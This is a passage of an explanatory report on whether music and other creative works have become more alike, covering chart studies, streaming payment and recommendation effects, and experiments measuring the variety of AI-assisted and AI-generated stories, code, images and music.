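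YouTube updated the tracks the newspaper pointed out, and Apple asked the suppliers to check theirs. Spotify said it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for people, but according to Houghton, some of the artists it left unlabelled were presenting themselves as human. The record company's report rated Deezer the most consistent. Deezer replied that uploaders can use tools to strip the traces its software looks for.

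Deezer says that its detector misses about two AI tracks in every thousand. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, about 180 would get through. The miss rate is probably higher for tracks altered to avoid detection, and people have the most to gain from altering tracks they expect to earn money. The detector is therefore likely to miss more of the successful songs than its average error rate implies.

Those songs affect the feedback loop most, since even a million unlabelled tracks change very little if nobody plays them. An unlabelled track with millions of plays gets recommended, and a predictor then learns from its success. Anyone collecting new human-made music as reference data would mistakenly include it too.

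Chaimanowong proposes a rule that doesn't require detecting AI use. The platform pays a bonus for undersupplied kinds of work, however they are made. In the jazz example, a bonus of 0.11 for every jazz work would bring the catalogue back to 20 per cent jazz, since just over half of jazz musicians would then work by hand. He finds that such bonuses can raise the platform's own profit, but in this example they would not. They would cost 0.022 per listener and bring in about 0.0005 of extra revenue, because listeners lose little when jazz is 15.6 per cent of the catalogue instead of 20. A platform that kept a larger share of revenue would have more reason to pay.

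## Whether popular music converged before and during streaming

Human musicians have worked in a similar feedback loop for more than a decade. A streaming service counts every play, records when listeners skip, and pays by the play, so artists and record companies can quickly see what succeeds and make more of it. If detailed popularity data make works more alike, songs should have become more alike since Spotify opened in the United States in 2011. But the two best-known studies of earlier decades disagree about whether songs were already converging.

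### Two answers for the years up to 2010

In *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012) used 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 from the Million Song Dataset, a public collection of software measurements of songs. They gave each beat three codewords, one each for the notes sounding, the timbre (the colour of the sound) and the loudness. They then drew a million beats from each five-year period and compared the periods.

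The common combinations of notes stayed the same, but the movement between them became more restricted. The average number of steps from one combination to another rose from 2.9 in the early years to 3.2 in the late ones, and there were fewer alternative routes. From 1965 on, the common timbres also took up a growing share of the beats, which Serrà and colleagues called a homogenization of the timbral palette. Median loudness rose by about 9 decibels.

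Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015) reached a different answer in *The evolution of popular music*. They analysed 30-second excerpts from 17,094 songs, 86 per cent of those that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. They used software to describe each song's chord changes and timbre, summarise them as a mixture of 16 "topics", and sort the songs into 13 styles.

Mauch and colleagues measured variety in four ways, including the effective number of styles. The two measures that changed most, the effective number of topics and the spread of the songs' features within a year, fell to a low around 1986 and then rose to a high in the early 2000s. Loud guitars and drum machines had displaced other sounds in the early 1980s, and rap later ended their dominance. Musical change was fastest around 1964, 1983 and 1991. The researchers concluded that the charts showed no progressive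 homogenization.

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | Serrà and colleagues | Mauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Music covered | Recordings of all kinds, mostly not hits | US chart songs |
| Unit | Single beats, pooled across songs | Songs, from 30-second excerpts |
| Features | Notes, timbre, loudness | Chord changes, timbre |
| Main question | How unevenly does music use its sounds? | How much do songs differ? |

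The last row alone could produce opposite results. Suppose that in one year every song mixes the same four sounds equally. The effective number of sounds across the pooled beats is then 4, although the songs are all alike. In a later year each song uses only one of the four sounds, and the sounds' shares of songs are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The pooled number falls to 3.6, so the palette is narrower, but the songs differ far more than before.

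Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, studied 6,661 songs in the Million Song Dataset that were also on the list of hits compiled by Mauch and colleagues. They used codewords much like those of Serrà and colleagues to measure how far each hit departed from the other hits of the same year. In pitch and rhythm, the hits were no more alike in 2010 than 50 years earlier. Timbre became more uniform and then regained its variety, and only loudness became steadily more uniform.

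The first study's data on the second study's songs give a result close to the second study's. This suggests that the choice of songs, or the choice to compare whole songs, matters more than how the software describes the sound. Parmer and Ahn did not make the same comparison for songs that never charted, so unsuccessful music may have converged while the hits did not. Hits and other songs can change differently. In the British data that Interiano and colleagues analysed, for instance, successful songs were happier than the rest even as music in general became slightly sadder.

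A third data set extends into the streaming years. In *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music*, Deruty, Meredith and Lattner (2023) measured how noisy 30,435 tracks released between 1961 and 2022 were, and how far their tones departed from the simple frequency ratios of a vibrating string. They found no narrowing of timbre in these two respects. Their tracks come from each year's highest-ranked albums on a ratings website, and albums that people still admire may not be typical of music made for playlists.

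### Likeness among recent hits

Few researchers have directly measured how similar hits have been to one another since 2010. The Pudding (2018), a data journalism site, compared Hot 100 songs on features computed by the company The Echo Nest, and found that the average difference between hits was shrinking. Some of its data came from Askin and Mauskapf, whose own work found that slightly unusual songs did better. The Pudding's most similar pair of number ones from 2007 to 2011, Katy Perry's "Teenage Dream" and Kesha's "We R Who We R", dates from 2010, so hits can be this similar without streaming. Parmer and Ahn found no such trend for pitch or rhythm in the Million Song Dataset, which The Echo Nest also helped to build, so the result depends on which features one compares.

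The Week's *From art form to asset* (2025) reports that 50 hip-hop songs from 2022 clustered more closely around similar tempos and keys than 50 from 2002. But the earlier songs came from Apple Music's retrospective list of the year's biggest hits, and the later ones from RapCaviar, a Spotify playlist. Editors choose playlist songs partly because they go well together, which could explain some of the clustering.

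*Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) compares the lyrics of songs entered in a song festival. Lyrics from the same year's festival appear to have become more similar to one another over time. This is evidence of homogenization in the strict sense, but only for songs that one festival selected. Some of the similarity scores rely on embeddings, so lyric length may have affected them.

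Journalists often support the complaint with a single shared pattern, such as the "Gen Alpha melody" in Euronews' *Why do so many hit songs sound alike?* (2026). A pattern found in many current hits is weak evidence of a trend, because earlier hits had stock patterns too. In Mauch and colleagues' data, plain major chords without changes were the most common harmonic topic in 43 of the 50 years.

### Simpler tunes and more repetitive words

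The evidence for simplification is stronger. Hamilton and Pearce (2024), in *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody*, transcribed the vocal melodies of the five biggest US songs of each year from 1950 and looked for sudden changes. They found strong evidence for two, around 1975 and 2000, which divide the period into three eras:

| Era | Notes per second | Average step between notes (semitones) | Range holding two thirds of the notes (semitones) |
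|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 1975–1999 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 2000–2022 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

A semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. Melodies also became more predictable in both pitch and rhythm. All of these trends began long before streaming, and the researchers found no further break after it arrived. They had only five songs a year, so they could have missed a modest break.

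Simple melodies can still differ from one another, although simplicity leaves less room for difference. Seven available pitches allow about 5.8 million eight-note tunes and five allow about 390,000, so songwriters could fill a chart from either set without repeating a tune.

Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period in *Decoding the evolution of melodic and harmonic structure of Western music*. They treated each of about 20,000 digital transcriptions from six broad genres as a network, with notes as points and moves between notes as links. By this measure, classical music became simpler, as did jazz after an early rise in complexity. Pop, rock, hip hop and electronic music stayed roughly level, so this wider sample provides no evidence that streaming simplified them. The genres became more alike, mainly because classical music and jazz moved towards the level of the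 others.

The transcriptions leave out timbre and lyrics, and the researchers ignored the drums. They got many of the release dates from a language model because Spotify often gave the date of a reissue. In a check against 100 pieces that they had dated by hand, the model was more accurate than Spotify on the older ones.

*Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive* (Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024) analysed 353,320 English-language songs released between 1970 and 2020, not only chart hits. The share of repeated lines rose in all five genres studied, about four times as fast in rap as in country. An *Author Correction* later reworded the paper's claims about vocabulary and song structure, so the growth in repeated lines is the safer finding.

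They fitted a single straight line to the whole half-century, so their analysis cannot show whether repetition rose faster after 2010. *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?* (Varnum, Krems and colleagues, 2021) found the same general trend in 14,661 popular American songs from 1958 to 2016. Lyrics were simpler in years when musicians released more new songs. One possible reason is that listeners with more to choose from favour songs that are easy to take in. Streaming could strengthen that effect by making songs cheaper to release, but the relationship held for decades before streaming.

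### Pay by the play

Of all the features of a song, streaming gives producers the clearest reason to change its length and introduction. According to Fortune (2019), services pay less than half a cent for each play, and a two-minute song earns as much as an eight-minute one. A play counts only after 30 seconds (econlife, 2023). *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) gives the example of a listener who spends 12 minutes on an artist. In that time, four three-minute songs earn a third more than three four-minute songs, because they bring four payments instead of three.

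The 30-second rule also penalises a slow start. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) reports that listeners skip a quarter of all streamed songs within the first five seconds and hear only about half to the end. Streams skipped that early earn nothing. The Economist's *The economics of streaming is changing pop songs* contrasts current pop songs with U2's "Where the Streets Have No Name" (1987), whose first lyrics come after nearly two minutes.

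Songs got shorter, but the decline began too early for streaming to be the whole cause. Statista's *The Shorter the Song, the Sweeter the Stream?* reports an analysis of 160,000 songs on Spotify, in which the average length fell from 4 minutes 19 seconds for songs released in 1990 to 3 minutes 17 seconds for those released in 2020. The decline started in 1990, about two decades before streaming became common in the United States, and songs from 1930 were about as short as those from 2020.

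Songs may have been getting shorter at a faster rate in recent years. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* cites a 2023 study for two figures, a fall of 2.5 seconds a year and a fall of 10 per cent over the latest five years. For a song of three and a half minutes, the second figure would mean about four seconds a year. Both can be right only if they cover different periods, in which case the recent decline was faster.

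Introductions have a similar history. The music theorist Hubert Léveillé Gauvin examined 303 US top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 in *Drawing listener attention in popular music*. On average, the vocals began after about 23 seconds in 1986 and about 5 seconds in 2015, according to SBS's *How music streaming is changing the sound and style of pop songs*. Most of those 30 years came before Spotify reached the United States. Léveillé Gauvin attributes the change to competition for the attention of listeners who can skip songs instantly, which CD players already allowed.

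A lower average length does not by itself make songs more alike. If every song lost 30 seconds, their lengths would differ by as much as before. To show homogenization, researchers would have to report the spread of song and introduction lengths as well as the averages.

Newer payment rules more directly favour concentrating plays on a few songs. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) describes Spotify's plan, announced in late 2023, to pay no royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams. At half a cent a play, the rule costs any one track less than $5. But a producer with a thousand different songs, each with 900 plays, would lose up to $4,500, while a producer with one song played 900,000 times would lose nothing.

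### What recommendations do to listening

Streaming services also choose much of what people hear. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, mapped millions of songs so that songs with similar listeners lay close together. They called a listener diverse if that person's songs were far apart. People who relied more on recommendations heard a narrower range. Those whose listening widened over time did so by relying less on recommendations and choosing more songs themselves.

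These are correlations, so they don't establish that recommendations narrow what people listen to. People with narrow tastes may find recommendations more useful, and in an experiment by the same researchers, recommendations did work better for less diverse listeners. The change over time could also come from people becoming curious about new music and then searching for it.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) tested the effect directly in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a randomized experiment on podcasts at Spotify. One group of users saw the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and background, while the other saw podcasts that software had chosen based on each user's music listening. The personal recommendations raised the number of podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. They lowered the average diversity of what each person heard by 11.5 per cent, but raised the diversity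 of what all users heard collectively by 6 per cent.

The two kinds of consumption diversity moved in opposite directions because personal recommendations sent different people to different podcasts but kept each person close to their existing interests. The popularity lists gave many people the same suggestions. A system that scores works for each listener can therefore spread the public's attention across more works than one that recommends whatever is popular, while narrowing the range each person hears.

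The experiment concerned podcasts, and neither study measured whether creators changed what they made. Personal recommendations could give musicians a reason to make music for small audiences, since a song can reach its listeners without ranking high on a general chart. Musicians should have more reason to sound alike on services where everyone sees the same list.

### Other causes of the same trends

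Payment rules and data on skipping may plausibly have sped up the trends toward shorter songs and faster openings. The case that they changed melody, harmony and timbre is much weaker. Payment rules do not favour any particular chord or drum sound, and the measured changes either began decades earlier or did not go in one direction. None of these studies compares countries that adopted streaming at different times, which would better test whether its arrival changed the songs written for each market.

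Shared software is a serious rival explanation. Hamilton and Pearce note that major studios adopted digital audio workstations, programs for recording and editing music on a computer, in the early 1990s. They speculate that these programs, which are built around loops, encourage musicians to repeat phrases. The drum machine is a better-documented parallel. The aggressive percussion it helped spread grew more common in the charts until 1990 and then declined, so a shared tool may make hits sound alike only temporarily. Technology can also widen the range of sounds. Deruty and colleagues link the greater inharmonicity of modern recordings to the layering of many separately recorded tracks.

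Changes in the mix of genres can move an average even if no genre changes. Suppose sung pop has 2 notes a second and rap-influenced songs have 4. If rap-influenced songs grow from 10 to 40 per cent of the hits, the average rises from 2.2 to 2.8. The changing mix cannot fully explain why lyrics became more repetitive, because repetition rose within each of the five genres.

Chart rules complicate any study that uses hits as its sample. Billboard began compiling its charts from electronic records of sales and airplay in 1991, the year to which Mauch and colleagues date the rise of rap. Some of that rise may reflect better counting of music that people were already buying. Billboard's "recurrent" rule, which removes older songs that have slipped down the chart, also took effect after 1991. *Music Popularity* (2018) shows a jump in the number of songs leaving the chart at week 20 in the 1990s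 and 2000s, but not before.

Album charts changed again when Billboard started including streams in 2014 and 2015. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) reports that the average stay of an album on the US and German charts had fallen from about 13 weeks in 1990 to 5 by then. It says streaming reduced the variety of charting albums. People buy an album once but may stream it for months, so counting streams can keep an old favourite on the chart even if listening habits haven't changed.

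*Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024) finds that the most popular songs now stay on the singles chart longer than ever, the least successful leave sooner, and fewer new artists get in. These findings cover concentration and turnover, so they don't show how alike the songs are.

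## How varied AI-made and AI-assisted works are

Fashion, software and payment rules all change at once, so it is hard to say which of them made hit songs more or less alike. Experiments with AI avoid much of this problem, because researchers can ask one program for a thousand works, or give AI help to some writers but not others. Most of the experiments so far concern text, and fewer concern pictures and music.

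### Writers with and without AI ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned the writers to three groups. The first worked alone, the second could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

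Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than the unaided stories and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure of how well a story suited its audience and how likely a publisher was to accept it. The writers had earlier taken a creativity test that asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. Most of the benefit went to those with low scores, and high scorers gained almost nothing.

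To measure variety, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and calculated how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Stories written with one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to their group's average than unaided stories were to theirs, on a 100-point scale on which the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points. That is about 0.56 standard deviations, so if the scores are roughly normal, a typical one-idea story was closer to its group's average than 71 per cent of unaided stories were to theirs. When writers could choose from up to five ideas, the difference was only slightly smaller, at 0.72 points.

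The stories in both AI groups were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were, so writers probably stayed near the model's first suggestion. Taking the suggestion improved each writer's story but made the stories less varied as a group. Each reader rated six stories, one at a time, and so would have had little chance to notice the similarity.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety.

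### Advertising campaigns with and without a person

In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) instead compared AI working alone with AI working with a person. They asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for an invented company selling lab-grown meat. Everyone had an AI assistant, either a generic one or one given part or all of a profile of the user's personality, skills and working style. The AI also wrote 100 campaigns by itself.

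All 100 AI-only campaigns scored 8 out of 10 for quality. A language model did the scoring, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of 200 human experts. The researchers also gave each campaign a creativity score, which was higher the less it resembled the average campaign, so in this report's terms it measures output diversity. The averages were:

| Who wrote the campaigns | Creativity score |
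|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 |
| People with the generic assistant | 53.7 |
| People with the partly personalized assistant | 56.5 |
| People with the fully personalized assistant | 52.3 |

Personalization made no clear difference overall. It raised the score by about 20 points among the best third of campaigns, which Kelley and colleagues take as a sign that it counters homogenization. But they selected that third by quality after the experiment, and full personalization had raised quality. The people who reached the top third with a personalized assistant may therefore have differed from those who reached it with a generic one. The large, clear difference was between campaigns with a person involved and campaigns without one. No group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show how varied campaigns made by people alone would have been.

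Higher-quality campaigns tended to be closer to the average, so someone who generated many and kept the top-rated ones would tend to keep the more similar ones.

### How text length can look like sameness

Most of these studies measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Longer texts can score higher even when nothing else has changed.

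Suppose a model describes every online comment with three numbers. The first reflects whatever all comments in English have in common, the second gardening and the third taxes. A short comment on gardening might be (1, 1, 0) and a short comment on taxes (1, 0, 1). To get the cosine, multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

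$$\frac{1\times1+1\times0+0\times1}{\sqrt2\times\sqrt2}=0.5$$

In longer comments, the common part tends to outweigh the rest. If the two vectors become (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), their cosine is 0.9. The comments are still about gardening and taxes, but judging by the score, they have become much more alike.

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Fengming Liu and Mingyu Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150. With DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences, the average cosine similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release, by 0.008 relative to the previous trend, which is an eighth of the change caused by length.

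Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Measured similarity fell with length and then levelled off. The earlier analysis treated this levelling off as the start of convergence. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real convergence, and still got 81 per cent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals.

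On the question-and-answer site Unix & Linux, answers lengthened from 95 to 110 words on average after ChatGPT's release, and the raw measure showed a jump in sameness. This jump was an error caused by longer answers, since random answers of matching length produced a jump at least as large.

The evidence from the story experiment is stronger. Doshi and Hauser assigned writers at random and used an embedding model suited to comparing texts, and Liu and Shu still found the effect with three other embedding models. However, the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 per cent longer than the others. With DeBERTa and a control for length, the effect shrank to 0.21 standard deviations and fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

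Differences in length are more likely to distort the results of studies that follow a website over several years. Liu and Shu examined 12 studies that compare time periods and found that none adjusted its similarity scores for length.

### Wording and ideas

Even a sound measure of similarity may detect similar wording when the concern is similar ideas. Burtch separated the two in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* by studying computer code, where the same method can be written in many ways. He used 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the machine-learning site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest was solving the same problem.

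One of his measures compared the literal text of the programs, and the other used embeddings designed to reflect what code does. He checked them on artificial programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. The first measure grouped the programs by naming style and the second by method, as intended.

After ChatGPT's release, the average distance between the texts of two programs in the same contest fell by 0.0017 a month compared with the earlier trend, or about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting point of 0.78. The distance between their methods did not change detectably. The programs converged most in variable names and in the routine steps of loading data and drawing charts, and did not converge in the commands that choose a learning algorithm. Burtch found the same result when looking only at people who had entered contests before ChatGPT existed.

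Two things weaken the contrast a little. In contests where more of the programs had comments that looked AI-written, the methods were also somewhat more similar, though the increase was about half as large as it was for the text. Burtch's is also one of the studies that did not adjust for length, so if AI assistants changed how long programs are, that may have affected both measures.

His explanation is that people keep the choices they care about and leave the rest to the software. A contestant who specifies the algorithm but not the variable names will get the same names as everyone else. The same reasoning may apply to music. Someone who asks for a sad piano ballad about a lost dog has chosen the mood, the instrument and the subject. The generator chooses the key, tempo, drum sound and mix, which are the features that chart studies measure.

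Language models may also make vocabulary more varied while the underlying ideas converge, as *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* proposes in a study of 372,793 applications to four American universities. Applicants who let a chatbot choose the story of a personal essay delegate the idea itself, which Kaggle contestants have a strong reason not to do because a better method can win the contest.

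### Sameness within and between language models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind Meta's ad tool) tested 25 language models on their own. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. For 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the 50 answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for the motto of a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

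For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Most of those pairs answered different requests, so they would differ even if the models varied little. The current version of the paper describes the figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison by pairing original answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than a comparison with random pairs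 suggests.

The original paper had described models' metaphors for time as forming two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors in 2,150 of the original team's answers, from 43 models, and found that 90 per cent used the river and 3 per cent used weaving. In 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models, about 80 per cent used the river. Among the 617 of these that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.9. This reflects one dominant comparison and many rare ones, though two equally common comparisons would give almost the same number.

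Nobody knows how this compares with what people would write. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might also choose it in most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

Telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The models can therefore give rare answers, but most users will presumably type the plain request.

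### Pictures passed back and forth

Small biases can add up when one model's output becomes another's input. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a prompt and a second model describe the picture, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts at seven randomness settings, for 700 runs in all.

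One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups that the researchers call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors.

The count of 12 groups is uncertain. The researchers chose it with a rule of thumb for when extra groups stop being useful, and the same rule gave 14 to 20 groups when they analyzed each randomness setting separately. Some groups are also broad, such as sports and action scenes. The drift is better established, because it appeared in all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models. Changing the describing model affected the size of each step far more than changing the image generator did. Any unusual detail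 that the description leaves out is lost from the next picture.

In this experiment, repeated copying between two fixed models produced this result without anyone selecting the best pictures, whereas the lock-in described earlier needs retraining on people's choices. The loop is artificial, since few people would pass a picture through a hundred rounds without intervening, but automated systems that write, illustrate and revise their own material could come close to it.

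### Generated music

Generated music has been studied less, but two teams have studied it on a large scale. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) tested three music generators that anyone can download. They produced prompts in five ways, ranging from leaving the prompt blank to filling sentence templates with musical words. Each generator made 10,000 instrumental clips with each method.

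The researchers then calculated the average distance between clips, where a larger number means more variety, and how well each clip matched its request. For comparison they used captioned, human-made tracks from the free music site Jamendo:

| Source | Average distance between clips | Match to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made tracks | 0.61 | – |
| DiffRhythm | 0.52 | 0.216 |
| MusicGen | 0.42 | 0.163 |
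| ACE-Step | 0.33 | 0.245 |

Tracks from all three generators (MusicGen, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step) were less varied than the human-made tracks. Keating and colleagues point out that ACE-Step is the newest, follows requests best and produces the least varied tracks, which they call a troubling trend. But three systems are too few to establish a trend, and DiffRhythm doesn't fit it, since it follows requests better than MusicGen and its tracks are also more varied.

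The generators overused C major and G major, relied heavily on piano, drums and bass guitar, and made more pieces with very few instruments. Loudness within a piece varied less from track to track than in the human recordings, but tempo varied at least as much. ACE-Step and DiffRhythm were slightly more likely than the human musicians to include a silence, while MusicGen almost never did.

In the median comparison, changing how requests were written altered the music between a quarter and a third as much as changing the generator did. One method of writing requests could produce only 64 different ones and another produced 10,000, but both led to about the same share of tracks with electric guitar. A musician who wants an uncommon sound may do better to try another generator than to rewrite the request.

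The human-made music may have been more varied partly because it mixed vocal and instrumental tracks. The generated clips were all instrumental, but some of the human tracks evidently had singing, since the researchers had to delete the "vocals" tag from their analysis of them. The human tracks also came from a free music site. If commercial recordings are more varied, as the researchers assume, the gap between human and generated music would be larger than they measured.

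In *Bias beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) studied four commercial music generators: Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. They wrote style descriptions and lyrics based on about 9,300 real artists from 79 countries, generated roughly 73,000 songs, and compared them with the artists' own recordings. Songs modelled on North American artists were closest to the originals. On one measure, songs modelled on Sub-Saharan African artists were 1.7 to 3 times as far from the originals, depending on the service.

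A large distance could just mean that the songs were poor imitations. The researchers therefore took the six regional genres with the worst results and checked whether the generated songs were closer to real pop and rock than to real songs in their own genre. This was true of five of the six genres for Mureka. Suno's versions of opera and ghazal, a sung form of poetry from South Asia and the Middle East, were closer to pop.

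The study by Solak and colleagues is the most direct evidence that commercial generators pull other styles towards the mainstream, but the researchers chose the genres they studied because the results were bad. Some of the descriptions may also have steered the generators that way. The one they print, for a Turkish band, lists pop/rock alongside Sufi music and Anatolian rock. The researchers did not measure how much the songs within a genre differed from one another, so their results show a shift in style more clearly than a loss of variety.

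Zhou and Lee, and later Zhou, Lee and Gu, studied artists on a large digital art site who began using image generators. According to Burtch, they found that the tools made the work less varied in some ways and more varied in others. He adds that artists on such a site do not share a goal, so a change in what they make may reflect a change in what their audience wants.

### Where the sameness comes from

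A chatbot begins as a base model, which has only been pre-trained. Developers then tune it on example requests and answers (instruction tuning) and on people's choices between answers (preference tuning). Researchers often blame these later stages for making chatbots' output less varied. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) list seven such papers in *Narrowing the Horizon*, but they treat everything after the base model as a single stage.

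Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined the training stages separately, using the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and four models whose developers had released intermediate versions. After instruction tuning alone, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most requests. Preference tuning, followed by training on questions with checkable answers, raised it only modestly.

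A cosine similarity of 0.7 is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, so this result alone shows little. The metaphor experiments are more informative. Fortier and colleagues tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that showed the format but avoided the five subjects tested. For four of the five subjects, including time and doubt, the model still favoured one comparison, which it could not have learned from the examples.

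They then added one metaphor for each subject to the examples. When that metaphor was the model's existing favourite, its share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. When it was the sixth most common choice, its share stayed between 1 and 12 per cent. A single strange metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. The sandwich metaphor took hold only when the examples included five to seven copies of it.

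Finally, they tested base models, which have had no tuning. Given the words "Here is a metaphor about time", the models produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put a typical chatbot phrase, "Sure! Happy to help.", in front, the models repeated themselves as chatbots do. One compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its responses, and two others compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of theirs.

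Fortier and colleagues conclude that tuning reveals and strengthens a sameness already present in the base model. But the varied answers were in the base model too, so one could equally say that instruction tuning makes the narrow behaviour permanent. Base models may also have learned this sameness from earlier chatbots' writing on the web, which would make some of it an effect of older models' tuning. The researchers suggest something similar about one of their models, which needed less prompting to converge, but they did not examine the training data. Their evidence is limited to metaphors on five subjects.

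Preference tuning probably reduces variety further. Sourati and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning from people's preferences reduced stylistic variety compared with instruction tuning alone. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports less varied vocabulary and grammar in newer, instruction-tuned models than in older models without such tuning, although the two generations also differ in other ways. How much variety a training stage removes depends on how heavily the developer applies it. In the image experiments described earlier, heavy tuning to a preference score cut the range of art styles by three quarters.

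### The effect of a popularity score

None of these studies examines a generator known to be tuned to predicted plays, likes or sales. Suno and Udio may or may not be tuned this way, and Solak and colleagues describe all four services they studied as black boxes. If Suno trained on its users' likes, that could explain some of the pull towards pop, but so could a shortage of ghazals in its original training data.

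The findings can therefore show how alike AI-made works become for reasons other than popularity tuning. To isolate the effect of that tuning, researchers would have to give the same generator the same requests before and after it and compare the results. Neither of the closest existing cases, Meta's ad writer and the piano model, combined a popularity reward with a measure of variety.

As in the four-style example, tuning would narrow the output if the score favoured what a generator already makes most often, and could widen it if the score favoured rarer works. Researchers could test this for AI-made songs by checking whether APEX gives higher scores to those in C or G major, or to those with the usual piano, drums and bass.
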